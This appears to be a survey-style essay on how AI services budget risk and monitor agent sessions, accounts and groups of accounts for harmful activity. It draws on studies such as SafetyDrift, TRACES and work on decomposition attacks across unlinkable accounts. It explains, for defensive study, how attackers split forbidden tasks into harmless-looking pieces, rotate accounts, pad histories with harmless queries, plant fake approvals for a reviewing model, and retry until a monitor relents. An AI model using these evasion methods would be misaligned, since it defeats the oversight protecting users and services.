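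These privacy losses add up, so ten answers with a loss of 0.1 each have a total loss of at most 1. This rule, called basic composition, often overestimates the total, because some answers make it look more likely that a given patient is in the data and others less likely, so the losses partly cancel. Advanced composition accounts for this, and its total grows roughly with the square root of the number of answers as long as the loss from each is small. For 10,000 answers at 0.01 each, basic composition gives a total of 100, which offers no meaningful protection. Advanced composition gives about 6.3, but allows a one-in-a-million chance of a larger loss.

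Both rules allow a researcher to choose each question after seeing the earlier answers. But in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) pointed out that the researcher has to fix the number of questions, and the privacy loss allowed for each, in advance. People exploring a database rarely work that way, and neither do agents. They therefore defined two tools that work when the allowed losses are chosen along the way. A privacy filter takes a budget and stops the questions before the total loss exceeds it. A privacy odometer has no budget and reports an upper limit on the loss so far.

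Rogers and colleagues proved that adding up the privacy losses gives a valid filter and a valid odometer. Putting the same losses into the advanced formula gives neither, because the researcher can choose later losses after seeing earlier answers. They found a corrected filter whose bound grows at the same rate as the advanced formula's but with larger constants. They also showed that an odometer's bound must sometimes be looser than a filter's, because it has to hold at every moment, not only at one stopping point.

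Later work has narrowed the gap. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) reported filters that match the advanced composition formula, including its constants. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the best such filter as still having somewhat worse constants than accounting with privacy parameters fixed in advance.

A system that tracks the whole distribution of possible losses instead of a single number, and stops when it reaches the budget, can still let a researcher exceed that budget. Regehr and colleagues proved this, as did Tran, Koskela and colleagues (2026) independently in *f-Differential Privacy Filters*. In a counterexample from Tran and colleagues, the researcher asks one question and then has two possible ways to continue. Either one stays within the budget if the researcher commits to it beforehand. But a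 researcher who picks between them after seeing the first answer can exceed the budget, even though the recorded total is within the limit on both paths. Regehr and colleagues show that for the usual kind of budget, the overshoot grows only slowly with the number of rounds.

An AI agent also chooses each step after seeing the last result, so plain addition is the safe default for its budget. A more generous formula needs a proof that it holds when steps are chosen this way. Regehr and colleagues report that, for all the common measures of privacy loss, running analyses in parallel loses no more privacy than running them in sequence, although the monitor must still update their shared total in a single operation.

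### Adding up small risks

A budget can also cover the chance of an accident. If each step has a 0.1% chance of causing harm and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one harm in 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Dependence between steps can greatly change this figure. Suppose the agent has a 0.1% chance of confusing the test database with the real one, in which case every step does harm, and that its steps are otherwise harmless. Each step then has a 0.1% risk, and so does the whole run. If instead exactly one of the 1,000 steps is sure to do harm, and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step still has a 0.1% risk but the run is certain to do harm.

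A gate can add up the risks of each step instead of modeling the dependence between steps. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that step *i* causes harm, given everything that has happened before it. If the gate never lets the sum of the *p*ᵢ exceed a budget *B*, the chance of any harm is at most *B*. This works because the expected number of harmful steps is at most *B*, and the chance of at least one can't be larger than the expected number. With a 5% budget and a 0.1% risk per step, the agent gets 50 steps. If the steps are independent, the true risk is 4.9%, so the sum only slightly overstates the risk when the budget is small.

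The weak point is the estimate of *p*ᵢ. Showing with 95% confidence that a kind of step does harm less than 0.1% of the time takes about 3,000 harmless trials. The estimate must also reflect the agent's history. Sending an email may be nearly harmless at the start of a session but dangerous once the agent has read a list of passwords. If the gate deducts 0.1% from the risk budget both times, it understates the second risk, and the second line of the budget proof fails.

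### Estimating risk from what the agent has done

*SafetyDrift*, the study that found points of no return in some kinds of task, estimates risk from the agent's history. Its monitor tracks three facts about a run: the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. The recorded levels of data sensitivity and tool power can only rise. Twelve rules map these facts to one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". An agent that has accessed sensitive data and takes an irreversible action over the network, such as sending an email, reaches "violated" and stays there.

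The researchers treated the levels as a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of moving to each level depends only on the current one. Raising the table of one-step chances, *P*, to the power *h* gives the chances over *h* steps. They estimated the table from 285 of 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and programming tasks. In communication tasks, an agent at the "mild" level had an 85% chance of reaching a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging tasks, the chance was below 5% from any level.

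The monitor raises an alarm when this probability passes a threshold. The table shows its results on the remaining 72 runs, 38 of which contained a violation.

| Monitor | Violating runs caught | Other runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords, such as any use of email | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Language model judging each step alone | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Language model shown three recent actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
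| *SafetyDrift* | 94.7% | 11.8% |

Its alarms came 3.7 steps before the violation on average, and each check took less than a hundredth of a millisecond.

These results are weaker evidence for tracking history than they look, because the type of task alone predicts violations almost as well. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs contained a violation, compared with 6 of the other 157. Across all 357 runs, flagging every communication and data-handling run before its first step would have caught 96.8% of the violating runs and flagged 11.7% of the rest. The *SafetyDrift* monitor receives the type of task, but the paper doesn't describe giving it to the other monitors in the table.

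The labels are also coarse. They record that the agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not whether the email contained any of that data, so an agent that removed the private details still counts as a violator. The researchers ran each task about nine times and split the runs by task type and outcome, so the test runs probably included many tasks the model had already been fitted on.

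*SafetyDrift* also concludes that every agent will eventually commit a violation if it runs unsupervised for long enough. This follows from the model, in which every level has some chance of leading to a higher one and the agent can never finish its task. Real agents do finish, so the five-step figures are more useful.

The study shows how a pooled risk estimate can mislead. Across all tasks, agents at the "mild" level were more likely to reach a violation within five steps (46%) than agents at the "critical" level (30%). Within each type of task, risk was higher at higher levels, but pooling reversed the order because the "mild" cases came disproportionately from communication tasks.

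### Where the limit comes from

The budget proof holds for any *B*, so a company has to choose the value some other way. It can start from the loss it could absorb and the time it would take to notice a problem. If an accountant reviews payments once a week, a limit of $5,000 a day allows a loss of up to $35,000 between reviews. If the company can afford to lose only $10,000, the daily limit should be about $1,400.

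The company could instead base the limit on ordinary use, setting it so that only one past session in a hundred would have exceeded it. This keeps false blocks rare but doesn't account for how much harm the company can bear. If ordinary use needs a limit of $3,000 a day and the tolerable loss allows only $1,400, no value of *B* satisfies both. The company then has to review payments more often or have a person approve whatever goes above the lower limit.

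Limits on risk and privacy loss are harder to check against experience. *SafetyDrift* treats its alarm threshold as a policy decision, and suggests that a medical agent should have a lower one than a coding assistant. In differential privacy, ε = 1 means that adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 2.7, but a hospital still has to decide whether that is acceptable to its patients.

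### Can unlike harms share one total?

A company whose agent handles both payments and customer records may want a single limit covering both, which requires an exchange rate between dollars and records. If one exported record counts as $5, a daily budget of $5,000 allows the agent to export 1,000 records on a day when it spends nothing. A company that would never accept that needs separate limits for money and records.

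Regehr and colleagues met a related difficulty in privacy accounting, where they proved that stopping based on the full distribution of losses is safe for every budget essentially only when all combinations of privacy losses can be ranked from least to most revealing. Their theorem doesn't cover other harms, but a shared total needs a similar ranking. The company must be able to decide which of any two mixtures of lost money and leaked records is worse.

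Converting everything to expected cost produces such a ranking, but the ranking isn't always sensible. A 0.1% chance of losing $1 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $1,000, but the first could bankrupt a small company.

*SafetyDrift* combines its three facts using rules instead of adding them. Accessing passwords puts the agent at "elevated", and an irreversible network action afterwards raises that to a violation. This suits harms that arise only from a combination, but the rules don't account for quantity, so emailing one customer's details leads to the same level as emailing a million customers' details. To limit the amount too, the monitor would need to count the records sent.

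Separate budgets for money, records and risk avoid the need for an exchange rate between them, but they let an agent nearly exhaust all three at once. A company that could survive any one of those losses but not all of them together also needs a limit on their total, at least for the harms it can put a price on.

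## Monitors that judge whole sessions and groups of accounts

A budget needs something to add up, such as dollars or exported records, and many harmful plans involve no such quantity. Suppose a user asks an agent when a neighbouring family goes on holiday, which of their windows are hidden from the street, and how long the local police take to answer a burglar alarm. All three requests use an ordinary search tool, and a house-sitter's agent could make the same calls. Only their purpose connects the requests, so a rule about tool names, amounts and recipients can't pick them out.

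A person who read all three questions together might become suspicious, and a language model can monitor millions of conversations in the same way. The monitor reads the history *h* and the proposed action *a*, then returns a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely they are to be part of something harmful. The service chooses a threshold and acts on anything that scores above it. An estimate can be wrong even when the log is correct, whereas an exact rule gives the right verdict whenever its wording and the log are right. In practice, any threshold therefore lets some harm through and stops some harmless work.

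### Reading one conversation

In the simplest case, all the pieces of a harmful task arrive in one conversation. Yueh-Han and colleagues studied this case in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025). A sequential monitor rereads the conversation at each new request, so it judges the latest piece together with the earlier ones.

Later work suggests that this is also the easiest case. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, split hacking exercises into pieces and used GPT-4.1 mini, a small general-purpose model, as the monitor. It caught essentially every attack at modest false-alarm rates when all the pieces stayed in one conversation, but only 20% of attacks when the pieces went to separate accounts. The monitor and its instructions were the same in both tests, so most of the difference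 probably came from how much of the attack it could read at once.

A monitor that reads the whole conversation still has to decide when to step in. Refusing at the first odd question would turn away the house-sitter, but by the time the plan is obvious, the agent may already have supplied everything the burglar needs. In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) aim to have the monitor step in at the earliest turn when sending the next reply would make the whole conversation sufficient for harmful action. The monitor therefore has to judge the draft reply as well as the request. If the agent finds nothing about the family's windows, for example, its second answer adds nothing to the burglar's plan.

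*HRGuard* (2026), a gate for conversations about manipulating people in relationships, limits both the score of each turn and a running total that decays over time. The running total made little difference in its tests, where versions with only one of the two limits fired in much the same way, most often at the second turn. In the main tests, the gate also received the user's role, either manipulator or victim. Without that information, it still detected manipulators but became somewhat less helpful to victims, perhaps because victims describe the same behaviour when they ask how to protect themselves from it.

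### Estimating risk while an agent works

An agent's session consists largely of tool calls and their results, and guard models trained on chat often judge these badly. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) tested three guard models on pairs of runs with the same messages and the same last action. The runs differed only in the description of the tool being called, which made the call unsafe in one of them. The guards' verdicts picked out the unsafe run no more often than chance. But a simple measurement of the activity inside the same models ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly, so the models contained relevant information that their verdicts didn't reflect.

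Some newer monitors therefore read a model's internal activity instead of prompting it for a verdict. *TRACES* (Li, Li et al., 2026) passes each step of a session through a second model, called the observer, and feeds the observer's internal activity to a small network. At each step, the network updates a numerical summary of the session and estimates the probability that the session will turn out unsafe. The network is trained on whole sessions labeled safe or unsafe, so nobody has to label individual steps. Training keeps the estimate low throughout safe sessions and lets it rise gradually in unsafe ones.

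The researchers tested one version of their monitor on ATBench, a collection of recorded agent sessions, about half of them unsafe. It flagged 92% of the unsafe sessions by the time they ended, compared with 74% for AgentDoG, the most accurate earlier monitor in the test. But it flagged only 41% before they ended, while AgentDoG flagged 55%. Li and colleagues note that early alarms alone prove little, because a monitor that flags nearly every session also raises many early alarms. They also measured how well each monitor's scores separated safe from unsafe sessions before the end. On this measure, where 50 is chance, their monitor scored 78 and AgentDoG 63.

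Their results also imply that the monitor judged about a fifth of the safe sessions unsafe, so a gate that relied on it would interfere with those sessions. The tests used recorded sessions, so they don't show whether the early warnings would have prevented any harm.

The monitor may also rely on signs that only correlate with harm in the test data. One pattern it learned is an agent that keeps collecting data after a search returns irrelevant pages. This behavior isn't harmful in itself, but 97% of the steps that best matched the pattern came from unsafe sessions.

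Such signs may not carry over to other agents. When Li and colleagues trained their monitor on ATBench and tested it on another collection, its accuracy was 69%, compared with 82% for a version trained on that second collection. It flagged more unsafe sessions early (54%, compared with 35%), as expected of a monitor that raises more alarms of every kind. Jiao and Anderson's monitor showed a similar drop. On a 100-point scale that weights safe and unsafe sessions equally, it scored 86 on benchmarks that were part of its training and 66 on benchmarks that weren't. The best existing guard scored 62 and 61 on the same two tests. A company whose agents use their own tools would probably get results closer to those on the unfamiliar benchmarks unless it trained the monitor on its own records.

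### Long sessions

A monitor that summarises a long session as it goes has to decide what to keep before it knows what will matter. This is hard because the signs of harm may be few, they may come many steps before the damage, and some mean nothing until the monitor combines them (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026, in *TRACE*, a different system from TRACES).

The TRACE paper compares its system with MAGE, which keeps a fixed-size text memory and updates it after each step. As the test conversations grew longer, the safety rate, the benchmark's main score, fell from 78% to 55% for MAGE but only from 79% to 76% for TRACE. TRACE gives the judging model the full transcript and a compressed summary of it, which is more practical when reviewing a finished session than when checking every action before it runs.

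*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses the session history to steer the agent itself. Before each action, a trained component compresses the history and feeds the result into the agent's model. The method relies on the model often behaving safely when it can see the whole task at once. The researchers recorded the model's safe response to an openly stated task, then trained the component to produce the same response when the task arrived in pieces. With this defence, fewer than 8% of attacks succeeded, compared with roughly 20% to 34% under the strongest competing defence.

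This steering makes the agent less likely to propose a harmful action but doesn't block any that it does propose, so a company would still need a gate. It also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of closed models don't have.

### One account over many conversations

Each of these monitors covers only the current session. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a monitor improves when it keeps state for the whole account.

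The researchers first needed questions that safe models refuse and weak models can't answer. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology to make them more harmful. They kept only questions that several capable models answered the same way, that Claude refused, and that two weak models usually got wrong. This left 50 of 4,800 candidates. When asked directly, GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3% of the time. When a weak model split each question into harmless-looking parts and combined GPT-5's answers, it was right 51% of the time.

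The parts were hard to recognise as harmful one at a time. The researchers compared them with parts of related questions that models answer willingly. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a monitor gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard 3, a widely used guard model, scored 0.60, and 0.76 after training on a fifth of the test material.

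Next, the researchers judged accounts instead of prompts. Showing a monitor the account's most recent queries worked when about half of them were harmful. But the monitor could read fewer than 100 queries at once, so an attacker could add enough harmless ones that it no longer saw the harmful ones. The researchers therefore kept the 30 most suspicious queries from the account's whole history and asked a model to judge them together. AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard as the judge, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model. Judging queries together seems to take more reasoning than a small guard model can manage.

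Harmless queries can still crowd harmful ones off the list. As a rough example, suppose an account has sent 400 queries, 20 of them harmful, and the monitor that scores them has an AUC of 0.76. On average, 24% of the 380 harmless queries, or about 91, score higher than a randomly chosen harmful one. The list has room for only 30, so only harmful queries with unusually high scores stay on it. For every classifier the researchers tried, adding enough harmless queries significantly raised the rate of false alarms.

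### Collecting evidence across accounts

An account's history helps only if the attacker keeps using the same account. The online monitor that Brown and colleagues built in 2026 doesn't need to know which accounts belong together, because it groups requests by their content. It handles each request in five steps:

1. **Score.** An ordinary monitor reads the current conversation and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
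2. **Embed.** Another model turns the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts on related subjects.
3. **Assign.** The system compares the embedding with the centres of its existing clusters, which are groups of related conversations. The conversation joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. **Store.** The cluster keeps the conversation and its score, and drops duplicates.
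5. **Escalate.** If the request's own score is high, or the cluster has gathered enough suspicious material from other sessions, a language model reads the request with the most suspicious related conversations and decides whether to refuse it.

The last step combines weak signals. For example, the system might add the five highest scores in a cluster and escalate when the total exceeds 2.5. If five accounts each send a request that scores 0.55, no single request looks alarming, but the total is 2.75, so the language model reviews the next request in that cluster before the system blocks anything. The system also requires several of the stored conversations to pass a minimum score, so one alarming conversation can't trigger a review alone.

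This monitor is fast because it compares each request only with the cluster centres, whereas Liao and colleagues' retrieval defence searches a bank of past queries. For about 99% of requests, responses took barely longer than with the ordinary monitor. Most of the slow requests were ones sent to the language model for review. Stored state grew in proportion to the number of clusters, so a service whose users keep raising new subjects would need to merge or delete clusters to limit storage.

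### What the online monitor caught

For the test, Brown and colleagues built an attack in which a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, directed several GPT-5.2 agents. Each agent received one piece of a hacking exercise but not the overall goal. The weaker model solved none of ten hard exercises alone but solved 37% to 40% of them with the agents' help. The researchers hid 50 such attacks, which they call campaigns, among harmless sessions of coding and web-browsing agents. They repeated the test five times with new harmless traffic.

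| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard, one conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Online, across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Online | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard, lower threshold | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Online, lower threshold | 85.0% | 4.30% |

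The online monitor was also faster. With 100 harmless conversations for each attack conversation, the measured time to detection fell from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4, or about 30%. Part of this gain comes from catching more campaigns, because a missed campaign counts at its full length.

At the same false-block rate of 1.47%, raising the catch rate from 55% to 65.8% means catching about five more campaigns out of fifty. A campaign counted as caught once the monitor refused any one of its requests, so the attacker might still have finished the rest or retried the refused request from another account. The harmless traffic probably included few security professionals, whose work most resembles these attacks, so a service with many such customers could see more false blocks.

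Brown and colleagues say their monitor helps with distributed attacks but doesn't solve the problem. It works only if the pieces of an attack leave enough related evidence to form a cluster, and its advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows. They expect an attacker who works hard to disguise the pieces could still complete part of a task.

### Lessons from attacks on the monitor

Six testers with full knowledge of the monitor spent two months trying to defeat it. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user identities. The researchers improved the design during the testing.

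Pieces of the same campaign could land in neighbouring clusters, none of which held enough evidence to prompt a review, so the final version looks at a set of related clusters for each request. Ambiguous conversations also stayed in a cluster's memory and caused false blocks long afterwards. The researchers removed duplicates and showed the reviewing model only the most suspicious conversations to address this.

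Some testers planted false approvals and verdicts in their conversations for the reviewing model to read. The monitor caught 528 of these 644 sessions (82%). The reviewing model is instructed to treat everything in a transcript as untrusted data, and the 18% miss rate suggests that this instruction isn't enough by itself.

The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, though the researchers hadn't designed it to. Testers tended to reuse variants of an attack that had nearly worked, even after changing identities, so the monitor could compare several attempts. As related activity built up across sessions, the monitor flagged more requests. But within one conversation, the flagging rate stopped rising after the first few thousand words.

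### Harmless groups that look coordinated

Monitors that group requests by content can also group harmless people who behave alike. For example, a hundred students with the same exam on Friday may ask very similar questions on Thursday night. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) measured this problem on real chat logs. The paper studied unauthorised distillation, in which someone uses many accounts to collect a model's answers and train a copy. Each week, the monitor looked for a group of accounts whose shared behaviour was more distinctive than that of harmless groups in earlier weeks.

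On 17 weeks of data not used to design it, the monitor caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. But the campaign's 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test. None of the detectors was both sensitive and reliable when the share was 2.5% or less, and 50 attackers on a service with 100,000 accounts would be only 0.05%.

The monitor also failed to distinguish testing a model from copying it. In the development data, harmless groups that ran a standard set of maths problems from three or ten accounts triggered an early version in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as real distillation did. A company comparing models before buying one could also look like it was distilling them.

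Harmless behaviour also changes over time. Khilar found that thresholds set to raise alarms in 1% of harmless weeks raised them in 12% of later harmless weeks, so a service has to keep recalibrating on recent traffic. Confirming that a threshold has a low false-alarm rate also takes a long time. If a monitor raises no alarm in 24 harmless weeks, we can be 95% confident only that its weekly false-alarm rate is below about 12%, however many conversations those weeks contain. Showing that the rate is below 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 alarm-free harmless weeks, or nearly six years.

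### What a 1.47% false-block rate means

If a service blocks 1.47% of a million harmless conversations, it makes 14,700 false blocks. Suppose the same traffic contains ten campaigns. At the rate in Brown and colleagues' test, the online monitor would catch six or seven of them, with about 2,200 false blocks for each campaign caught. In general,

false blocks per campaign caught = *f* × *N* / (*r* × *C*)

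where *f* is the false-block rate, *N* the number of harmless conversations, *r* the share of campaigns caught, and *C* the number of campaigns. The standard monitor, which catches 55% at the same false-block rate, would cause about 2,700 false blocks for each. Evidence from other accounts therefore improves the ratio by less than a fifth. How rare attacks are matters much more. With one campaign in the million conversations instead of ten, the online monitor would cause about 22,000 false blocks for each one it caught.

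The burden on an individual is also larger than 1.47% suggests. If someone has 20 conversations a month and false blocks strike at random, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9853²⁰ ≈ 26%

False blocks probably wouldn't affect users at random, though. A security tester might get one every week, while someone who uses an agent to plan meals might never get one.

A stricter threshold reduces false blocks but misses more campaigns. To limit false blocks to 200 per million conversations (0.02%), the service would have to cut its false-block rate to less than a seventieth of the rate in the test.

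### Responses milder than refusal

Few alarms are correct when attacks are rare, so the right response depends on what a false alarm costs. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is correct. A response is worth making if

*p* × harm prevented > (1 − *p*) × cost to a harmless user

In the example with ten campaigns, *p* is about 1 in 2,200 if each caught campaign sets off one alarm. A refusal that costs a harmless user $50 of lost work is then worthwhile only if refusing a real attacker would prevent more than about $110,000 of harm. For a short delay that costs the user $2, the threshold is about $4,400, provided the delay is enough to prevent the harm. The defence that Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested for single accounts is much harsher. It denies every later request from a flagged account, so a customer can lose the whole service because of a false alarm.

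Human review can correct false alarms, but only if there are few enough to read. At five minutes each, 14,700 alarms would take 1,225 hours, or about 150 working days. Reviewing a cluster as a single case would take less time, because one decision can cover many accounts. Khilar's results support using alarms this way. When one of his detectors fired, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but they were only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts, so a reviewer would still need to find the rest. In another test, Khilar started with 30% of a campaign's accounts known, and a search for similar accounts recovered 96% to 100% of the whole campaign. He set the thresholds using the correct answers and assumed that the campaign's size was known, so a real search would probably find fewer accounts. Reviewers also have to read users' conversations, which intrudes on their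 privacy.

A delay gives a slower, more capable model time to read the evidence, or allows more evidence to arrive. It suits actions that can wait, such as sending an email or releasing a new version of a program. It is less useful against a campaign that can continue from other accounts in the meantime, unless the service also delays related requests from the same cluster of accounts.

The service can also narrow the agent's permissions after an alarm. A coding agent might still read and edit files but need a person's approval before connecting to a machine outside the company. The estimate then only decides which exact rules apply, and an ordinary gate enforces them. A harmless user waits for one approval, while an attacker who needs that connection has to fool a person to complete the attack. This doesn't work when the attacker only wants information, like the burglar in the opening example.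 Once the agent has answered the third question, the service has no later action to restrict.

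## When one person uses many identities

A monitor can add up what one account does, but the harm from decomposition depends on who ends up with the answers. Suppose the pupil using the school's writing assistant asks for each part of the essay from a different account. The pupil still gets a whole essay, even though no account receives more than one part. How well a monitor can deal with this depends on what the service can learn about the people behind its accounts.

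### Two ways of grouping the same requests

A linkable group is a set of requests that a service can connect to each other, for instance because they come from the same account or payment card. A pooling group is the party that combines the answers, whether or not the service can see it. The pupil's five accounts are five linkable groups but one pooling group. If thirty pupils share a school account and work separately, they are one linkable group but thirty pooling groups.

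A monitor that keeps state for each account gets both cases wrong. It never evaluates the one pupil's five requests together, and it may block the school account because five pupils each asked for a different part of their own essays. Keeping state over all traffic would catch the first pupil, but it would also combine requests from strangers, who on any school night will ask for an introduction, three arguments and a conclusion within minutes of each other.

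Some accounts carry requests from many strangers. Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (2026) reports on servers that pool accounts with American AI companies and give each customer a key to the pool. The AI company can see the relay but not the customers using it. Team Cymru, the firm that found the relays, couldn't read the requests, so nobody knows how many were harmful.

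### Why a new identity is cheap

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur studied networks of computers that store data or do work for one another. Such a network might keep copies of a file on several computers so that no single dishonest one can destroy it. This protection fails if one computer poses as all of them, which Douceur called a Sybil attack. He argued that such attacks are always possible without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic conditions.

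His proofs cover networks that test newcomers by making them use resources, such as computing power to solve a puzzle. A computer ten times as powerful as the weakest member can pass ten such tests at once. Even a weak computer can acquire any number of identities unless the network tests all newcomers simultaneously, because its computing power is free again after each test. If a sign-up puzzle takes an hour, one computer can open 24 accounts a day.

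Having existing members vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker who controls enough members to satisfy the rule can use them to vouch for any number of false identities.

An AI service has a central operator that can ask users for a phone number, a payment card or a passport. The operator then relies on the issuers of those, and a person who can get several phone numbers can still open several accounts. Researchers have found it hard to prevent this without an issuer. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reviewed 90 papers and found that about half either recommended certified identities or described the problem without solving it.

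### When two worlds look the same

In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun and colleagues worked out the best that any monitor could do against an attacker with unlinkable accounts. Their ideal monitor has unlimited memory and computing power. It is given the text, time and order of every request from every account, along with which requests the service can link. It can even be given the exact function each request asks for, however the request is worded. But it must decide before it releases an answer, and it has no information about who combines the answers outside the service.

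Suppose three new accounts ask the burglar's three questions, about a family's holiday, the hidden windows of their house and the local police. All three accounts might belong to the burglar, or they might belong to a house-sitter, a window cleaner and a resident who is writing to the council about crime. The requests and accounts are identical in both cases, so the monitor must respond the same way. If it allows all three requests, the burglar gets a complete plan in the first case, but nobody gets one in the second.

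Sun and colleagues prove that nothing the service computes from the requests, including a draft answer or a risk score, can reveal which world it is in. The service would need information from another source.

The proof rules out certainty but not good guesses. For example, three accounts that opened within a minute of each other and pay with the same card probably belong to one person. To limit guessing too, Sun and colleagues add the stronger premise that nothing visible to the monitor makes any one request for a given piece more likely than another to be the attacker's.

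### The price of stopping an attack

Suppose a forbidden task needs three pieces, and harmless users request those pieces 40, 10 and 25 times during the attack. The monitor can stop the attack by withholding any one piece, and withholding the second blocks the fewest harmless requests. It can't tell the attacker's request for that piece from the ten harmless ones, so it must block all eleven to be sure of stopping the attack. If it may block only one harmless request on average, it can withhold the piece 10% of the time, and the attack succeeds 90% of the time.

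In general, the lowest success rate to which any monitor can hold the attacker is

1 − *B*/*D*

or zero if *B* is larger than *D*. Here *B* is the average number of harmless requests that the monitor blocks during an attack, and *D* is the number it would have to block to be sure of stopping the attack. For a single task, *D* is the number of harmless requests for the least requested piece. If the monitor has to protect several tasks, *D* is the sum of these numbers over all the tasks. The formula assumes that tasks don't share pieces and that the attacker makes one attempt at each piece.

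In Sun and colleagues' main dataset, *D* is 1,998 of the 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces, so stopping every attack would mean blocking 17.5% of these requests. If the service lets the monitor block only 1% of them, or about 114, attacks succeed at least 94% of the time.

### Why regular customers help

The monitor can do much better when it can recognise harmless users. Suppose an engineering firm asks for one of the pieces 100 times a month from the same account, while the attacker always uses new accounts. The monitor can block each new account's first request for that piece. The firm loses one request in 100, and an attacker who makes only one attempt never gets the piece.

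Sun and colleagues replayed the same harmless requests under different assumptions about accounts. Stopping all single-attempt attacks meant blocking about 0.8% of the harmless requests when all the requests for a piece came from one stable account, and 17.5% when every harmless user arrived through a new account.

Most services probably fall between these extremes. The researchers also randomly assigned the harmless requests to accounts in many different ways and let the monitor block 1% of those requests. Across these assignments, the median attack success rate was 80%, and most rates fell between 36% and 91%.

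### What changes when people try again

Attackers who are blocked may try again, and so may harmless users. Let *R* be the number of attempts that each person may make. Let β be the share of harmless requests for the pieces that the monitor blocks, counting every retry. Let *d* be the share of harmless users whom the monitor would have to shut out completely to be sure of stopping every task. The lowest possible attack success is then

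1 − β / (*d* × (*R* − (*R* − 1)β))

The formula follows from counting requests. To withhold a piece from someone, the monitor must block all *R* of that person's attempts. Suppose it withholds the chosen pieces with probability *x*. On average, each harmless user then sends 1 + (*R* − 1)*dx* requests, of which the monitor blocks *Rdx*. Setting the ratio of blocked to sent requests in these averages equal to β and solving for *x* gives the fraction in the formula. The attack succeeds with probability 1 − *x*.

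The table uses β = 1% and *d* = 0.0506, a value from the researchers' replays.

| Attempts allowed | Calculation | Lowest attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 0.01 / 0.0506 | 80% |
| 2 | 1 − 0.01 / (0.0506 × 1.99) | 90% |
| 16 | 1 − 0.01 / (0.0506 × 15.85) | 99% |

This rise depends entirely on how the service counts false blocks. A harmless user who tries sixteen times and never gets an answer counts as sixteen false blocks. The 1% limit therefore lets the monitor shut out only 0.063% of harmless users when each has sixteen attempts, compared with 1% when each has one. If the service instead limits the share of harmless users it shuts out, attack success stays at 80% however many attempts it allows. This limit seems fairer, since harmless users care most about whether they ever get the answer.

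Retries also help the attacker in a way that doesn't depend on the counting. Real monitors are inconsistent and may allow one wording of a request after blocking another. If a monitor blocks each attempt with an independent probability of 90%, the chance that at least one of sixteen attempts gets through is

1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 81%

A monitor can prevent this by blocking every request for a piece, whatever its wording, but then harmless users can't get that piece either.

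The attacker also learns from each refusal, while the service never finds out whether it refused an attacker or a harmless user. In Sun and colleagues' simulations, a fixed attack had a median success of 47.2%. A standard learning algorithm that knew only whether its earlier requests had been allowed or blocked reached 99.4%. The simulated monitor didn't change during the learning, so its behaviour was easier to learn than if it had kept updating its defences, as a real service might.

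### A test with matched harmless requests

To test real monitors, Sun and colleagues wrote synthetic programming tasks with forbidden purposes that each needed two to six separate functions. Commercial models refused the tasks when given them whole. The attacker's own model, an open-weight model with its refusals removed, couldn't complete them alone. But it could split them into requests for single functions, which a commercial service answered. The researchers ran the resulting code to check that each function worked and that together they completed the task.

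Language models then rewrote each request for a harmless setting. A rewritten request was kept only if the answer passed the same tests as the attacker's piece, so each matched harmless request yields code the attacker could have used. The main dataset has 91 tasks, 365 functions and 11,393 matched harmless requests. Another 1.5 million requests, mostly from real chatbot users, served as unrelated traffic.

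The researchers compared eight practical monitors with no monitor and with one that was told exactly which function each request asked for. Each monitor could block at most 1% of the matched harmless requests and 0.5% of the unrelated ones. The table shows results, with one attempt per piece, on 11 groups of related tasks that the researchers hadn't used to train or tune any monitor.

| Monitor | Attacks that succeed | Matched harmless requests blocked |
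|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Best practical monitor within both limits | 99% | 0.3% |
| Told the exact functions, one record per account | 100% | 0% |
| Told the exact functions, one record for all traffic | 0% | 25.5% |
| Also told who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

The monitor that kept one record per account missed every attack because the attacker used a new account for each piece. Keeping a single record for all traffic stopped every attack but also blocked a quarter of the matched harmless requests, because the monitor refused anyone who asked for the last missing piece. Only the monitor with information about who combined the answers stopped every attack without blocking any of the harmless requests.

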